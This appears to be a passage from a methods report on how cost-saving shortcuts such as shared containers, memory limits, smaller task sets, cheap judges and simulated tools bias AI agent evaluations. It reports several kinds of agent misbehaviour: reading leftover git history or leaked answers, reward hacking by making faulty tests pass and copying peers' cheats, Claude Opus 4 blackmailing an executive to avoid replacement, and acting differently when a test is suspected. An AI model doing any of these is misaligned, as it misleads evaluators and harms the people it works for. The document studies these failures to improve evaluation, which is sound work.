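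A comparison between agents is less reliable if each agent runs on its own machines. When one agent's machines crash more often, the evaluator will see a difference between agents that the machines caused.

### Answers within reach

In some of Anthropic's internal evaluations, Claude gained an unfair advantage on some tasks by examining the git history (a project's record of code changes) left over from previous trials. Anthropic does not report how much this raised scores, whether it changed any conclusion, or why the history was still there.

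Singh (2026) had to discard the entire first run of *DreamBench-SWE*, a benchmark that tests whether coding agents remember what they learned in earlier work sessions. Each test has three sessions on one software project, and the last usually depends on a detail from the earlier ones, such as an arbitrary marker that a reviewer asked for. An audit found that agents could read files outside their task folder, including the hidden answers and reference solutions, so an agent could have passed a test without remembering anything from the earlier sessions.

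Singh repeated the experiment in containers that held the current task but none of the scoring material. It is unclear how much the leak affected the scores. A simple memory system that stores earlier events word for word scored about 73% before the fix, 59% in an early isolated pass, and 73% again in the completed run on the original 22 tests. The scores varied too much for anyone to have found the leak by looking at them. Singh rejected the first run because the answers were reachable, without having to show that any agent had read them. Singh does not attribute the missing isolation to cost.

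### Memory limits and crashes

Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* has the best measurements of how machines affect results. Anthropic noticed that its scores on the command-line benchmark Terminal-Bench 2.0 did not match the official leaderboard. Up to 6% of tasks were failing because of container errors, most of them unrelated to the model's ability.

The benchmark recommends an amount of processing power and memory for each task. Container software has separate settings for the amount a container is guaranteed and the limit above which it is killed. Anthropic's system set both to the recommended amount, so a momentary spike in memory use could end a trial. The official leaderboard uses a provider that allows temporary spikes. Anthropic does not mention saving money as a reason for its stricter limit.

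To measure the effect, Anthropic ran the benchmark with the same Claude model, scaffold and tasks under six resource settings, ranging from strictly enforced limits to no limit. The table shows the three settings that Anthropic describes in the most detail.

| Resource limit | Infrastructure errors | Success compared with the strictest setting |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended amount | 5.8% | – |
| Three times that amount | 2.1% | about 2 points higher, within noise |
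| No limit | 0.5% | 6 points higher |

Raising resources from the strictest setting to three times the recommended amount mainly prevented crashes. The error rate fell by 3.7 percentage points, but success did not rise significantly, because most of the trials that had been crashing would have failed anyway.

Above that level, infrastructure errors fell by only another 1.6 points, while success rose by almost four. Even if every trial that avoided an infrastructure error had succeeded, more than two points of the gain must have come from trials that would otherwise have failed for other reasons. Anthropic attributes this to agents now being able to use memory-intensive approaches, such as installing large packages or running demanding test suites.

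One task requires fitting a Bayesian network, a statistical model of how variables depend on each other. Some models start by installing the standard data-science packages. Under a tight memory limit, the container runs out of memory during the installation, before the agent has written any of its solution. Other models write the mathematics from scratch, which needs far less memory. A tight limit therefore tests whether an agent can work economically, while a generous one tests whether it can make use of large resources, and both are reasonable things to test.

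The effect went in the same direction for other Anthropic models, though its size varied. Anthropic has not rigorously tested models from other companies. The effect was much smaller on SWE-bench. Anthropic ran 227 of the benchmark's software problems ten times each at several memory settings, and the success rate was only 1.54 percentage points higher with five times the baseline memory. These tasks need fewer resources, so a smaller effect is expected.

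A six-point difference could easily change a ranking, because the leading models are often only a few points apart. Anthropic does not describe a case where this happened, but it advises scepticism about gaps below three points unless the evaluators have documented and matched their set-ups. It also recommends giving each task a guaranteed amount of resources and a separate, higher limit, chosen so that scores at the two levels differ by no more than noise. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a limit of three times the recommended amount met this criterion.

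This advice is sensible for comparing models, but following it could understate a dangerous capability, because an attacker whose agent runs out of memory can rent a larger machine. An evaluator who wants to know what an attacker could achieve should therefore also run the test with generous resources, for the same reason that a token cap should reflect the attacker's budget.

Machines can also affect results without crashing. Anthropic has seen success rates vary with the time of day, probably because the model responds more slowly when traffic is heavy, but it has not measured the effect. In a test with a time limit, slower responses leave the agent time for fewer steps. A developer can reserve hardware for its own evaluations, but outside evaluators usually must share the public service.

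### Shared boundaries in public evaluations

Running trials in separate containers does not guarantee that they are isolated from one another. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, September 2026) audits 14 evaluation deployments from 15 public code repositories. The deployments cover agents that write code, browse the web, and operate computers and phones. The Tencent researchers read the default settings and launch instructions and tested some of the isolation boundaries. The table lists the cases they consider most relevant.

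| Deployment | Boundary | Status between trials |
|---|---|---|
| mini-SWE-agent | container network | shared |
| WebArena, through BrowserGym and AgentLab | website accounts and data | shared, but scheduling rules reduce interference |
| SWE-bench Pro | workspace used for scoring | shared by attempts at the same task |
| Harbor | container network | separate |
| Inspect | container network | disabled |
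| τ-bench, retail tasks | shop data | new for each trial |

Agents that are properly isolated while they work can still affect each other's results afterwards if their work is scored in a shared workspace. Wu and colleagues confirmed that one attempt could overwrite another's files. They also found that readers can't tell from a benchmark's name which boundaries apply, because different groups run the same benchmark on different systems. Readers would need to know the exact set-up to judge whether the trials were independent.

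The audit identifies where information could pass between trials but does not measure how often this happens. The boundary tests involved no AI models, so they do not show whether an agent would find or use these paths. The audit also does not establish why developers chose these defaults, so it is not evidence that anyone shared resources to save money.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that in July 2026, roughly 1,200 OpenAI evaluation agents that were meant to be isolated communicated through a shared service. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the service as a tool for installing software. Because the agents communicated, their trials were not independent.

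### How leakage changes a behaviour result

Leaked work can affect how an agent behaves as well as what it can do. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, measured this in 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents, counting each agent once per round it worked. The agents were given programming problems in which one of the visible tests was wrong, so every correct solution failed it. The instructions forbade tampering with the tests or writing code to fit particular test inputs. Agents could honestly submit a correct solution that failed the test or stop and report the problem, or they could cheat by making the faulty test pass.

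In the main experiments, agents could open a file with their teammates' earlier submissions, each marked as accepted or rejected. Only 4% of agents that saw only honest work cheated, compared with 94% of those that saw a cheating submission that had been accepted. The sharing was deliberate, but an evaluator who fails to clear old submissions could expose agents to much the same information.

Suppose those two rates apply to an evaluation of 100 trials, run one after another, in which every accepted submission stays visible. Each agent has a 4% chance of cheating until one does, and a 94% chance afterwards. On average, about 72 of the 100 agents would cheat, compared with four if the trials were isolated. With only ten trials, there would be a 66% chance of seeing no cheating. An agent that appears honest in a short evaluation could therefore cheat in most trials of a longer one.

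A leak could also change which model looks safer. In a later experiment on three OpenAI models, Vaid varied the number of accepted cheats in the record, with 78 agents in each condition.

| Model | No cheat visible | One accepted cheat | Three accepted cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% cheated | 96% | 100% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

When no cheat was visible, gpt-4.1 cheated less often than gpt-5.6-terra, but the gap could be chance. When one accepted cheat was visible, gpt-4.1 cheated much more often than gpt-5.6-terra, by a gap far too large to be chance. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 trials in which it could see an accepted cheat, so a leak would not have changed its result.

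The label on leaked work strongly affects whether agents copy it. Copying fell from 96% to 68% when an added line said that an audit had reversed the work's acceptance. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them cheated too. A leftover file in an ordinary evaluation would often have no label. In the closest test, agents working alone were given a functioning cheat as unattributed code, and cheating rose from 4 in 60 to 12 in 60. This rise is much smaller than in the teams, and the samples are too small to measure it well.

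Even telling agents how their code would be graded increased cheating. Among agents working alone with nothing to copy, 30 of 68 cheated when their instructions said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. In the comparison group, which had an empty record and no such instruction, 4 of 68 cheated. A leaked grading rule could therefore increase cheating even if no examples of cheating leak with it.

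Vaid also tested unlabelled work in networks of 256 agents, where each agent could see the code of six neighbours. On the first problem, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. On the second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. How easily cheating spreads evidently depends on the problem, so an evaluator cannot use the 44% figure to correct the results of a leaky evaluation that uses different tasks.

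Agents that had seen an accepted cheat and then got a new problem in the same conversation cheated 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents whose first problem came with an empty record. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32% respectively. Starting a new conversation removed most of the carry-over, which supports giving every trial a new session as well as clean files.

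Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, so the results show how agents respond to leaked work but not how often work leaks. All of Vaid's tasks involved programming with one faulty test, but Wu and colleagues found a similar effect in 20 scenarios from other fields, including finance and medical communication. Four model set-ups caused harm in 0–5% of normal tasks, but in 40–95% when they had to continue a harmful task that another model had apparently begun. When asked directly for the same harmful action, they caused harm 5 to 45 percentage points less often than when continuing the task. Continuing another model's harmful task is an extreme form of leakage because the agent receives the unsafe work as its own history.

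### What isolation costs

An evaluation can isolate trials from each other and still keep an agent's files and memory within a trial. *AgentCanary* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) runs each of its 496 security tasks in a temporary container and resets it afterwards. Some tasks need several sessions, for example to see whether a malicious instruction in the agent's memory takes effect later. For these, the container keeps its files and memory between sessions of the same trial, but nothing passes to other trials. Software automatically prepares the emails, web pages, bank accounts and other materials for each task. This software takes work to build, but it makes resetting the materials routine.

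The extra machines needed to isolate trials are often cheap compared with running the model. In the ORBIT experiments, doubling the spending on machines would have raised the total cost by less than 4%. Isolation is much more expensive when agents need graphics processors, which made up most of the cost of METR's AI research runs.

Memory limits involve a similar trade-off. A machine with 64 gigabytes of memory can hold 16 containers if each is guaranteed four gigabytes, but only five if each is guaranteed 12. An evaluator could instead keep all 16 by guaranteeing each container four gigabytes and letting it use up to 12. But if six containers reached that limit at the same time, they would need 72 gigabytes, and some trials would fail because of other trials' memory use. This arrangement works only if large spikes rarely coincide.

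Isolation can also make a test less realistic. Singh's containers lacked Python and the usual testing software, so agents could not run the project's tests on their own work. Every memory system had the same limitation, so the comparison is still fair, but the agents were probably less successful than they would be in normal use. The containers also needed a network connection to reach the model, so Singh claims only that agents could not access the scoring files, not that they were fully isolated.

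Many deployed agents share files and read each other's work. Vaid argues that evaluations should therefore let agents see the graded work of others. An evaluator can allow this and still keep trials independent by treating each team as one trial, giving each team its own environment, and deciding in advance what its members can see. Twenty isolated teams of five agents then count as 20 trials, not 100.

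### Testing for leakage

The easiest test is to put a random string in one trial's environment, or among the hidden answers, and check whether it can be reached from another trial. Singh used a planted file to confirm that neither the agents nor the model maintaining their memories could reach protected material, and that both could still do their work. Reaching the string even once proves that a boundary is open, but failing to reach it rules out only the routes that the evaluator checked, and a capable agent may find others.

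Running tasks and agents in random order can reveal effects that build up over time, because without such effects later trials should succeed about as often as earlier ones. A steady rise in success would suggest that agents are benefiting from leftover work, while a fall could mean that files or accounts are getting damaged. The test needs many trials. Even with 200 trials and a success rate near 50%, the gap between the first and second halves would have to be about 20 points for an evaluator to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

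Random order also makes comparisons fairer. If one agent always runs after another, only the later one can find files the other left behind. Assigning trials to machines at random, and spreading them over several days as Anthropic suggests, keeps a faulty machine or a temporary slowdown from affecting only one agent's score. But randomisation cannot remove an effect that raises every agent's score by the same amount.

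To measure that effect, an evaluator has to run the same tasks in fresh and reused environments, assigning each trial at random. The difference between the two success rates estimates the bias from reuse. Detecting a rise in cheating from 7% to 20%, as in Vaid's test with the unattributed code, takes about 100 trials in each condition. Detecting a six-point change in a success rate near 50% takes about 1,100 in each condition, or fewer if the evaluator compares results task by task. The reused environments must contain what real trials leave behind, because an environment used only for easy or failed trials may contain nothing worth copying.

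Evaluators should also record why each trial ended and on which machine. Wu and colleagues exclude infrastructure failures from their harm rates because a crash is not evidence of restraint. This exclusion can still bias the rates if agents that use heavy-handed methods crash more often, so evaluators should report the number of crashes alongside the score. If the crashes cluster on one machine or in one hour, the trials were not independent.

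Searching the transcripts for hidden answers can catch leaks that the other tests miss, but someone has to read the matches. Singh's automatic scan flagged several trials in which the suspicious text came from material the agent was allowed to see.

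## When do smaller test sets, cheaper judges and simulated settings mislead?

Evaluators can also save money by replacing the measurement they want with a cheaper one, called a proxy. They might run 40 tasks instead of 200, or give the agent a simulated bank instead of a real one. Proxies often rank agents roughly correctly. They are much less reliable for estimating how capable or harmful an agent is, and they can miss rare failures. These errors are mostly biases, so running the cheap test more often will not remove them.

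### Fewer tasks

A task that every agent solves, or that none does, cannot show which agent is better. Item response theory, a branch of statistics that exam designers use, measures how much a task reveals about ability. In its simplest form, for an agent that solves the task with probability p:

information = p × (1 − p)

The result is 0.25 for a task that 50% of earlier agents solved, 0.21 at 30% or 70%, and 0.05 at 5%. An evaluator who wants to rank agents can therefore keep the tasks that about half of earlier agents solved and drop most of the others.

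Tests made up of single questions can be made much smaller and give similar results. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* describes a reduced version of HELM, a broad collection of language tests, that used 100 to 200 times less compute and ranked models in nearly the same order. Another project cut an exam from 14,000 questions to 100, with an error of about 2%.

Agent benchmarks have proved harder to shrink. In *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, Ndzomga (2026) studied eight of them, with 33 scaffolds and more than 70 model configurations. The study kept only the tasks that 30–70% of earlier agents had solved, which removed 44–70% of the tasks. The EvalEval Coalition's survey describes this as a 2 to 3.5 times reduction. Agents' rankings on the remaining tasks had an average correlation of 0.94 with their rankings on the full benchmarks, where 1 means an identical order.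 On the six benchmarks with usable cost data, the filter would save about $450 of the roughly $720 that it costs to test a typical agent.

Part of the reason is that agent benchmarks are already small. Those in the study have between 45 and 307 tasks, and shrinking a 50-task test a hundredfold would leave less than one task. A single attempt at a long task also gives a noisy result, and success on one task only weakly predicts success on another, with average correlations between tasks of 0.03 to 0.30. A subset that works well for agents in one scaffold may also work less well in another.

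A smaller test set can preserve the ranking of agents without accurately predicting their full scores. Ndzomga compared ranking and score accuracy under several conditions, using R² to measure how well the subset predicted full scores. An R² of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means no better than guessing the average.

| Agents whose results the subset had to predict | Rank correlation | R² for scores |
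|---|---|---|
| one agent at a time | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| agents released later | 0.90 | 0.71 |
| agents in a new scaffold | 0.92 | 0.65 |
| a random fifth of the agents | 0.90 | 0.54 |

These figures are somewhat optimistic because they come from whichever selection method worked best on each benchmark. On the web-navigation benchmark, R² fell below zero for agents in a new scaffold, but the rank correlation stayed above 0.90.

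Suppose a hacking test has 40 easy tasks, 40 medium ones and 20 hard ones. Two agents both solve every easy task and 28 of the medium ones, but one solves none of the hard tasks and the other solves ten. Their full scores are 68% and 78%, but on a subset with only the medium tasks, both score 70%. The subset leaves out the ten results that matter most for safety, which are break-ins that earlier agents could not manage. Hard tasks are nearly useless for ranking agents that all fail them, but an evaluator of dangerous capabilities wants to know when an agent first solves one.

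Ndzomga advises against using the filter for claims about absolute capability and recommends a full run after a large jump in ability. The paper also defends rankings by arguing that unrepresentative tasks and faulty grading bias even full benchmark scores, but that many such distortions don't change the order of agents. That is a good argument for a leaderboard, but it doesn't help a developer decide whether an agent needs stronger safeguards, because the least dangerous of five agents may still be too dangerous.

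Later methods predict scores better if the evaluator already has full results for many other agents. Johnson and Helm (2026), in *Task-Efficient Agent Evaluation Using Cached Traces*, used results from 107 systems on SWE-bench Verified and 65 on Terminal-Bench 2.0. For each new system, an algorithm chose 20 tasks one at a time, based on how much information each would add. The predicted full scores were off by an average of 3.4 and 3.7 percentage points respectively, even when the earlier results included no system from the same model family. Guessing the average score of the earlier systems would have been off by 14 and 16 points.

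Johnson and Helm also had a language model summarise each transcript, and compared the summaries with those of earlier systems. This helped most when very few tasks were available. After one random task on SWE-bench Verified, it reduced the average error from 12.7 points to 8.1, but after 20 well-chosen tasks it made almost no difference.

Other recent subsets have similar errors. A 40-task version of the test in *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) needs 17% of the usual runs and was off by 3.3 points on results not used to choose the tasks. *cua-speedrun* (2026), which tests computer-use agents, estimated full scores from 32 tasks with an average error of 4.4 points. Random tasks with a balanced mix of difficulties had an error of 5.1 points, so careful selection reduced the error by less than a point. An evaluator who can accept an error of three or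 four points is therefore no longer limited to a 3.5-fold reduction. None of these are safety tests, though, and in a safety test an error of that size could put an agent on the wrong side of a risk threshold.

All of these methods assume that new agents will resemble old ones. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (Ling, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a review of 119 papers on shrinking benchmarks, warns that when new models are much stronger, methods based on past results may lose their advantage over random sampling. *Submodular Benchmark Selection* (2026), which selects whole benchmarks instead of tasks, found that new models in one collection were harder to predict than randomly chosen ones, whichever selection method it used. According to *Efficient SWE Agent Benchmarking via Trajectory-Aware Evaluation* (2026), choosing tasks purely for their information tends to produce a set that is too hard and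 too similar, which makes the estimate of the full score worse. Differences between old and new models are especially a problem for safety evaluations, because developers mostly run them on models that are stronger than their predecessors.

Rare failures are even easier to miss with a smaller test set. If an agent causes harm in two of 120 tasks, a random subset of 24 tasks will miss both about 64% of the time. *LLM Benchmark Compression via Maximum Independent Set Prompt Selection on Proximity Graphs* (2026) warns that its own method may drop rare abilities that matter for safety.

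*MemRiskBench* (Jiang, Yuan and Li, 2026) measured this loss on a test of how agents misuse what they remember, for example by revealing one user's information to another. It cut 120 episodes to 24 and checked whether the subset still identified the two worst of five small models. Choosing the subset by grouping similar episodes kept the ranking almost intact, with a correlation of 0.96, but identified only one of the two, so an evaluator would have cleared a model that the full test flagged. Sampling evenly from every type of risk did worse, identifying about a third of the high-risk models on average.

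Jiang and colleagues' selection method identified both models, but they had chosen the episodes using results from those same five models. When they left one model out, the method chose 20 episodes about conflicting memories and only one about each of the other four types of risk. The omitted model had failed 23 of the full test's 24 episodes about leaking information (some of these may be refusals, which the default scoring counts as failures). The subset made this model look slightly better, with an average score of 81% compared with 78% on the full test. A study of only five small models can't show how often this happens, but its result is a good reason to keep every task that tests a severe harm and cut only from the rest.

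### A simpler task

An evaluator can also keep all the tasks and drop the most expensive part of each. OpenAI did this with Code-Dev, the cheaper version of its paper-reproduction test. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) gives cost as part of the reason.

The full test breaks each paper into many small criteria. Each covers whether the agent wrote code that appears to implement a method correctly, whether the code ran, or whether its output matches the paper's results. Code-Dev keeps only the criteria about writing code. Nobody runs the agent's program, so the evaluator needs no graphics processor, and grading costs about $10 per paper instead of $66. Starace and colleagues expected the agent's work to take half as long, which would save another $4,000 over the 20 papers.

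OpenAI's o1 scored 43.4% on Code-Dev and 24.4% on the full test with the same scaffold. The two scores had a correlation of 0.48, which means that Code-Dev results account for only about 23% of the variation in full results. Starace and colleagues also give a formula for converting one into the other:

full score = 0.45 × Code-Dev score + 5 points

For a Code-Dev score of 43.4%, the formula gives 24.5%, almost exactly the measured result. This match is not evidence that the formula is reliable, because a line fitted by the usual method always passes through the average of its data. The correlation also comes from a single model, so it does not show whether Code-Dev would rank two models correctly, let alone whether the formula holds for agents that are better at getting their code to run.

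Starace and colleagues call Code-Dev a "preliminary noisy indication" of performance on the full test, but later researchers have relied on it more heavily. *ReproAgent* (2026) uses it as the main benchmark for a system that reproduces papers. *What Makes AI Research Replicable?* (2025) ran only a subset of Code-Dev's papers and limited some agents to one hour to control costs, adding two more shortcuts to the use of Code-Dev in place of the full test. The only published figure for the correlation between Code-Dev and full-test scores appears to come from a model released in 2024.

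A simpler test can also change what developers build. *AutoReproduce* (2025) describes a system that normally debugs its code by running it repeatedly, which makes the code much more likely to work. Its developers removed this step for Code-Dev because nobody would run the code. The system did well on the benchmark without the step it would most need in real research.

The choice of tasks can affect an evaluation's results more than any other part of its design. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports on agent tests run jointly by members of NAAIMES, the network of government AI institutes. In the hacking tests, they ran two open models on two collections of capture-the-flag tasks and varied the temperature, prompts, tools and token limit. None of these affected success as much as the choice of collection. One model solved over half of Intercode,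 the easier collection, with 125,000 tokens per trial. Neither model solved much more than 5% of Cybench, which has professional-level tasks, with 150,000. The institutes did not use Intercode to save money, but an evaluator who ran only one collection would reach very different conclusions about what these agents can do depending on which one they ran.

### A cheaper grader

Automatic tests can pass work that a person would reject. In 2025, METR tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 tasks from open-source software projects. The agent's code passed the projects' tests 38% of the time, but none of the passing code that METR reviewed was good enough to add to the project without changes. In a larger METR comparison in 2026, project maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the solutions that passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified. Unlike human programmers, the agents had no chance to respond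 to criticism, so the result does not show that they couldn't produce acceptable work.

The tests overstated how much useful work these agents could do alone. Whether that matters for safety depends on the harm. Untidy attack code can still break into a website, so a program that checks for a stolen secret measures the right thing. If the worry is that agents could take over the work of AI researchers, code that passes tests but that no colleague would accept is much weaker evidence of danger.

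Reading transcripts can reveal both undeserved passes and serious harm that the score leaves out. Kapoor and colleagues searched 1,634 transcripts from three benchmarks for such cases. They found agents that looked up answers online, wrote plausible results directly into their programs to pass the tests, or booked flights with the wrong credit card. A web benchmark typically gives zero both to an agent that declines to answer and to one that leaks a user's card details, although only the second causes harm.

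Some scores were too low. In roughly 40% of failed tasks, the agent had run into an obstacle such as a crashing browser or a missing file. On one benchmark, some models, including Claude Opus 4.1, found the right information but did not answer, because the instructions told them not to guess. Automatic grading can also make scores too high. An agent that did nothing would have passed 38% of the airline tasks in the original τ-bench.

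Kapoor and colleagues threw out every result they had obtained with a scaffold from τ-bench's official repository because its worked examples included real test questions. They discovered this only after paying for the runs, though searching the transcripts of a few early trials could have revealed it for much less money. They checked by hand a sample of the transcripts their search flagged, which shows how often a flag was right but not how many problems the search missed.

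More expensive judge models do not always grade better. Human experts needed tens of hours to grade one attempt at reproducing a paper, so Starace and colleagues tested five models as judges on work that humans had already graded.

| Judge | Criteria graded as the humans did | Cost per paper |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 63% | $8 |
| o3-mini | 83% | $66 |
| o1-mini | 81% | $72 |
| GPT-4o | 74% | $120 |
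| o1 | 84% | $830 |

Random guessing would have matched 48% of the human verdicts, so the cheapest judge was not much better than chance. OpenAI chose o3-mini; the most expensive judge was only one point more accurate and cost over 12 times as much. All five models are now old, so the figures are useful mainly as a reminder to test several judges before choosing one.

A judge that is 83% accurate can still distort a score. Suppose it is wrong about 17% of the criteria an agent meets and 17% of those it doesn't. An agent that meets 20% of the criteria would score 0.2 × 0.83 + 0.8 × 0.17, or about 30%. The score is too high because the agent fails most criteria, which gives the judge more chances to wrongly pass it than to wrongly fail it. Using thousands of criteria would make the average precise but wouldn't remove the ten-point error.

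Judging whether an agent behaved safely seems to be at least as hard. In the other part of the joint exercise, the institutes gave two agents 156 tasks in each of nine languages to see whether they would commit fraud or leak sensitive information. Two models and human reviewers judged the results. The larger model disagreed with the humans in 15–36% of cases, depending on the language, and the smaller one in 23–41%. Seah and colleagues used model judges to find out how well they work, and do not give cost as a reason.

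The judges were usually more lenient than the humans, so relying on them would have made the agents look safer. In one task, the agent was told to move money out of stolen accounts, and the judges treated the request as harmless. In others, the agent started carrying out a malicious instruction and then stopped to ask a question. Humans counted this as a failure, but some judges passed it because the agent had not finished. One judge classified the result as an "outright refusal" even after noting that the agent had started the harmful task.

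The direction of the error varied. Both judges were stricter than the humans in Mandarin Chinese, so adding a fixed number of points to every result would have made some of them less accurate. The human reviewers also disagreed with one another, for instance about whether it is safe to send personal data to a doctor without removing the name, and some were quicker than others to mark a case as impossible to judge. Part of the 15–36% therefore reflects unclear rules, which a better judge would not fix.

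### A simulated setting

Asking a model what it would do takes far fewer resources than building tools and letting it act, but it may make the model look safer. In the joint exercise, the two agents handled an average of 46% and 23% of tasks safely. An earlier exercise by the same network tested models in conversation, and even the worst category there had a higher pass rate than the best agent result. The best conversational results were around 99%, compared with 60–70% for the best combinations of agent and risk.

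The two exercises used different models and topics, so the gap does not measure the effect of tools alone. The scoring also contributed to the gap. On harmless but ambiguous tasks, an agent could fail by doing harm, by refusing, or by being unable to use the tools. About 30% of harmless tasks in English ended in an execution failure, so some of the apparent danger was only trouble using the tools. In a cleaner comparison by Wu and colleagues, models caused harm less often when asked for it directly than when they had to continue a harmful task already under way. A test made up only of direct requests would have missed part of that risk.

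The institutes simulated all of their tools, mainly to avoid real-world accidents. Faults in a simulation can make an agent look either more or less safe. The simulated GitHub did not accept a common way of searching by user, so agents failed when they kept searching as they would on the real site. In other tasks, the evaluators had hidden malicious instructions in web pages and social media profiles, and agents copied them as ordinary text without treating them as instructions. An agent can pass such a test because the attack was unconvincing, and still be hijacked by a more convincing one.

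Agents sometimes recognise that a setting is artificial. Seah and colleagues counted at least two cases in English for one agent and five for the other. In one case, the agent created a false identity and used it to apply for a social security number, then warned that it was "crucial to use such simulations responsibly and ethically". If an agent does something harmful because it believes the setting isn't real, the test overstates the danger.

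Recognizing a test can also make an agent behave better. In a 2025 experiment by Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 worked in a simulated company where it could blackmail an executive to avoid being replaced. It did so in 55% of the trials in which it wrote that the situation seemed real, and in about 7% of those in which it wrote that the situation was probably a test. The two groups of trials may have differed in other ways, so suspecting a test might not explain the whole gap. Still, an evaluator who saw only the trials in which the model suspected a test would have reported a much safer model. Since the error can go in either direction, evaluators cannot correct for it without knowing what the agent believed, and an agent does not always write that down.

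Shortening scenarios also saves compute, but it can reverse a conclusion. PaperBench compared how well o1 and people who had or were studying for a doctorate in machine learning could reproduce research. o1 was ahead in the early hours, but its score barely rose after the first hour, and the humans overtook it after about a day. On three papers, the best human attempts reached 41.4% after 48 hours of work, compared with 26.6% for o1. Anyone who stopped the comparison after six hours would have concluded that o1 was better.

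If only the agent's own score matters, the same plateau justifies a short test. *What Makes AI Research Replicable?* cites it as the reason for stopping agents after an hour, which probably lowered their scores only a little. The same limit would lower the score much more for an agent that makes better use of many hours, so evaluators have to check whether scores still plateau with each new generation of agents.

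In behaviour tests, longer scenarios give agents more time to forget a rule or confuse old information with new. For four of the five models in *MemRiskBench*, success fell steadily from the easy episodes (5–8 turns) to the hard ones (15–25 turns). The hard episodes also contained more distractions, so length explains only part of the fall. The late failures in *BLINDSPOT* are more direct evidence that a short scenario can miss harm.

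### Screening before costly tests

The best reason to simulate tools is that using real ones is often unacceptable. No institute could let an agent send real phishing emails or empty a real account as a test. Simulations are also easier to repeat. Some of the datasets in the joint exercise originally used a language model to imitate the tools, but its responses varied from run to run, so the institutes replaced it with handwritten tools to give agents in every language the same conditions. They could then cover about 1,400 combinations of task and language, which would have been very hard to arrange with real banks and inboxes.

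Cheap tests are also useful for deciding which agents need an expensive one. The reduced version of HELM evaluates every model roughly and only the best in detail. The saving depends on how many agents go through to the second stage. The EvalEval Coalition's survey gives estimates of about $9,500 for a full PaperBench run and about $4,200 for Code-Dev. At those prices, screening 20 agents with Code-Dev and giving five of them the full test would cost $131,500 instead of $190,000, a saving of 31%. If 12 or more needed the full test, screening would cost more than testing all 20 in full.

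A screening test is safest when it covers a step that the dangerous task requires. An agent that cannot write the code for an experiment cannot reproduce its results, so a very low Code-Dev score is fairly good evidence that the full score will also be low. A high score is only a reason to run the full test. Because missing a danger is usually worse than running an unnecessary test, the evaluator should set a low threshold score for further testing, and an even lower one if the judge or the tasks are noisy.

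This reasoning does not apply well to behaviour tests. Harm in a simulation is a good reason to investigate further, but an agent that behaves well there could still cause harm elsewhere, since it may have recognised the test or never met the situation that would have made it misbehave.

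## How can the bias from a shortcut be estimated?

An evaluator can estimate the bias from a shortcut by running a random sample of scenarios with both the shortcut and the full evaluation, then averaging the differences. Adding the average difference (full minus shortcut) to the shortcut's overall result corrects for the bias. If full runs are not feasible, the evaluator has to model the missing results or report a range that covers them. Most of these methods come from medicine, economics and robotics, and researchers have tried few of them on agent safety evaluations.

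### Running a sample both ways

Suppose an evaluator runs 400 short trials of a behaviour test, each in a different scenario, and finds harm in 12% of them. The evaluator then draws 50 further scenarios at random from the same collection and runs each twice, once with a short limit and once with a long one. Only the long trial shows harm in seven scenarios, only the short trial does in one, and the two trials agree in the other 42.

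corrected rate = 12% + (7 − 1) ÷ 50 = 24%

The standard error combines the uncertainty of the cheap rate with that of the difference:

standard error = √[0.12 × 0.88 ÷ 400 + (8 ÷ 50 − 0.12²) ÷ 50] = 5.6 points

This gives a 95% interval of roughly 13% to 35%. If the developer had promised safeguards at 20%, the short trials alone would have put the agent safely below the threshold, but the corrected interval includes 20%. Over 90% of the variance comes from the 50 pairs, so adding more short trials would hardly narrow the interval. The interval is approximate because it depends on only eight disagreements. An exact test of whether the two limits give different results has a p-value of 0.07.

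The short trials add surprisingly little precision here. If they found harm in six of the 50 paired scenarios, the long trials found it in 12. Those 50 long trials alone would have given an estimate of 24% with a margin of about 12 points, and adding 450 short ones reduces the margin only to 11. If a short trial costs $1 and a long one $10, the whole design costs $950, which would buy 95 long trials and a margin of about nine points. A paired audit makes more sense when the short trials already exist, cost far less than a tenth as much as the long ones, or agree more closely with them.

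Statisticians call this approach prediction-powered inference, because it treats the cheap result as a prediction of the costly one. A refined version, PPI++, decides how much weight the cheap results deserve:

estimate = costly rate in the audit + λ × (cheap rate in the main test − cheap rate in the audit)

Setting λ to 1 gives the simple correction above. PPI++ uses the λ that minimises the variance, about 0.6 in this example, which reduces the margin only from 11.0 to 10.4 points. When the shortcut's results do not predict those of the full trials, λ falls to zero and the estimate uses only the full trials.

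Robotics researchers have used the same idea to combine simulated and physical tests. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) describes SureSim, which runs a small number of robot tasks both in reality and in simulation, then uses the differences to correct a much larger set of simulated results. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) reports that the extra simulations did not improve precision when simulated and real outcomes were only weakly correlated.

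A paired audit depends on three main assumptions. The audited scenarios must be a random sample of the scenarios the evaluator wants to draw conclusions about, the agent and scaffold must stay the same, and the full test must give the right answer. If the full test is still too short, or if the agent recognises both versions as tests, the correction does not remove the resulting bias. As in any other estimate, the evaluator must also treat scenarios that are variants of one another as a group.

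### Auditing some transcripts more often than others

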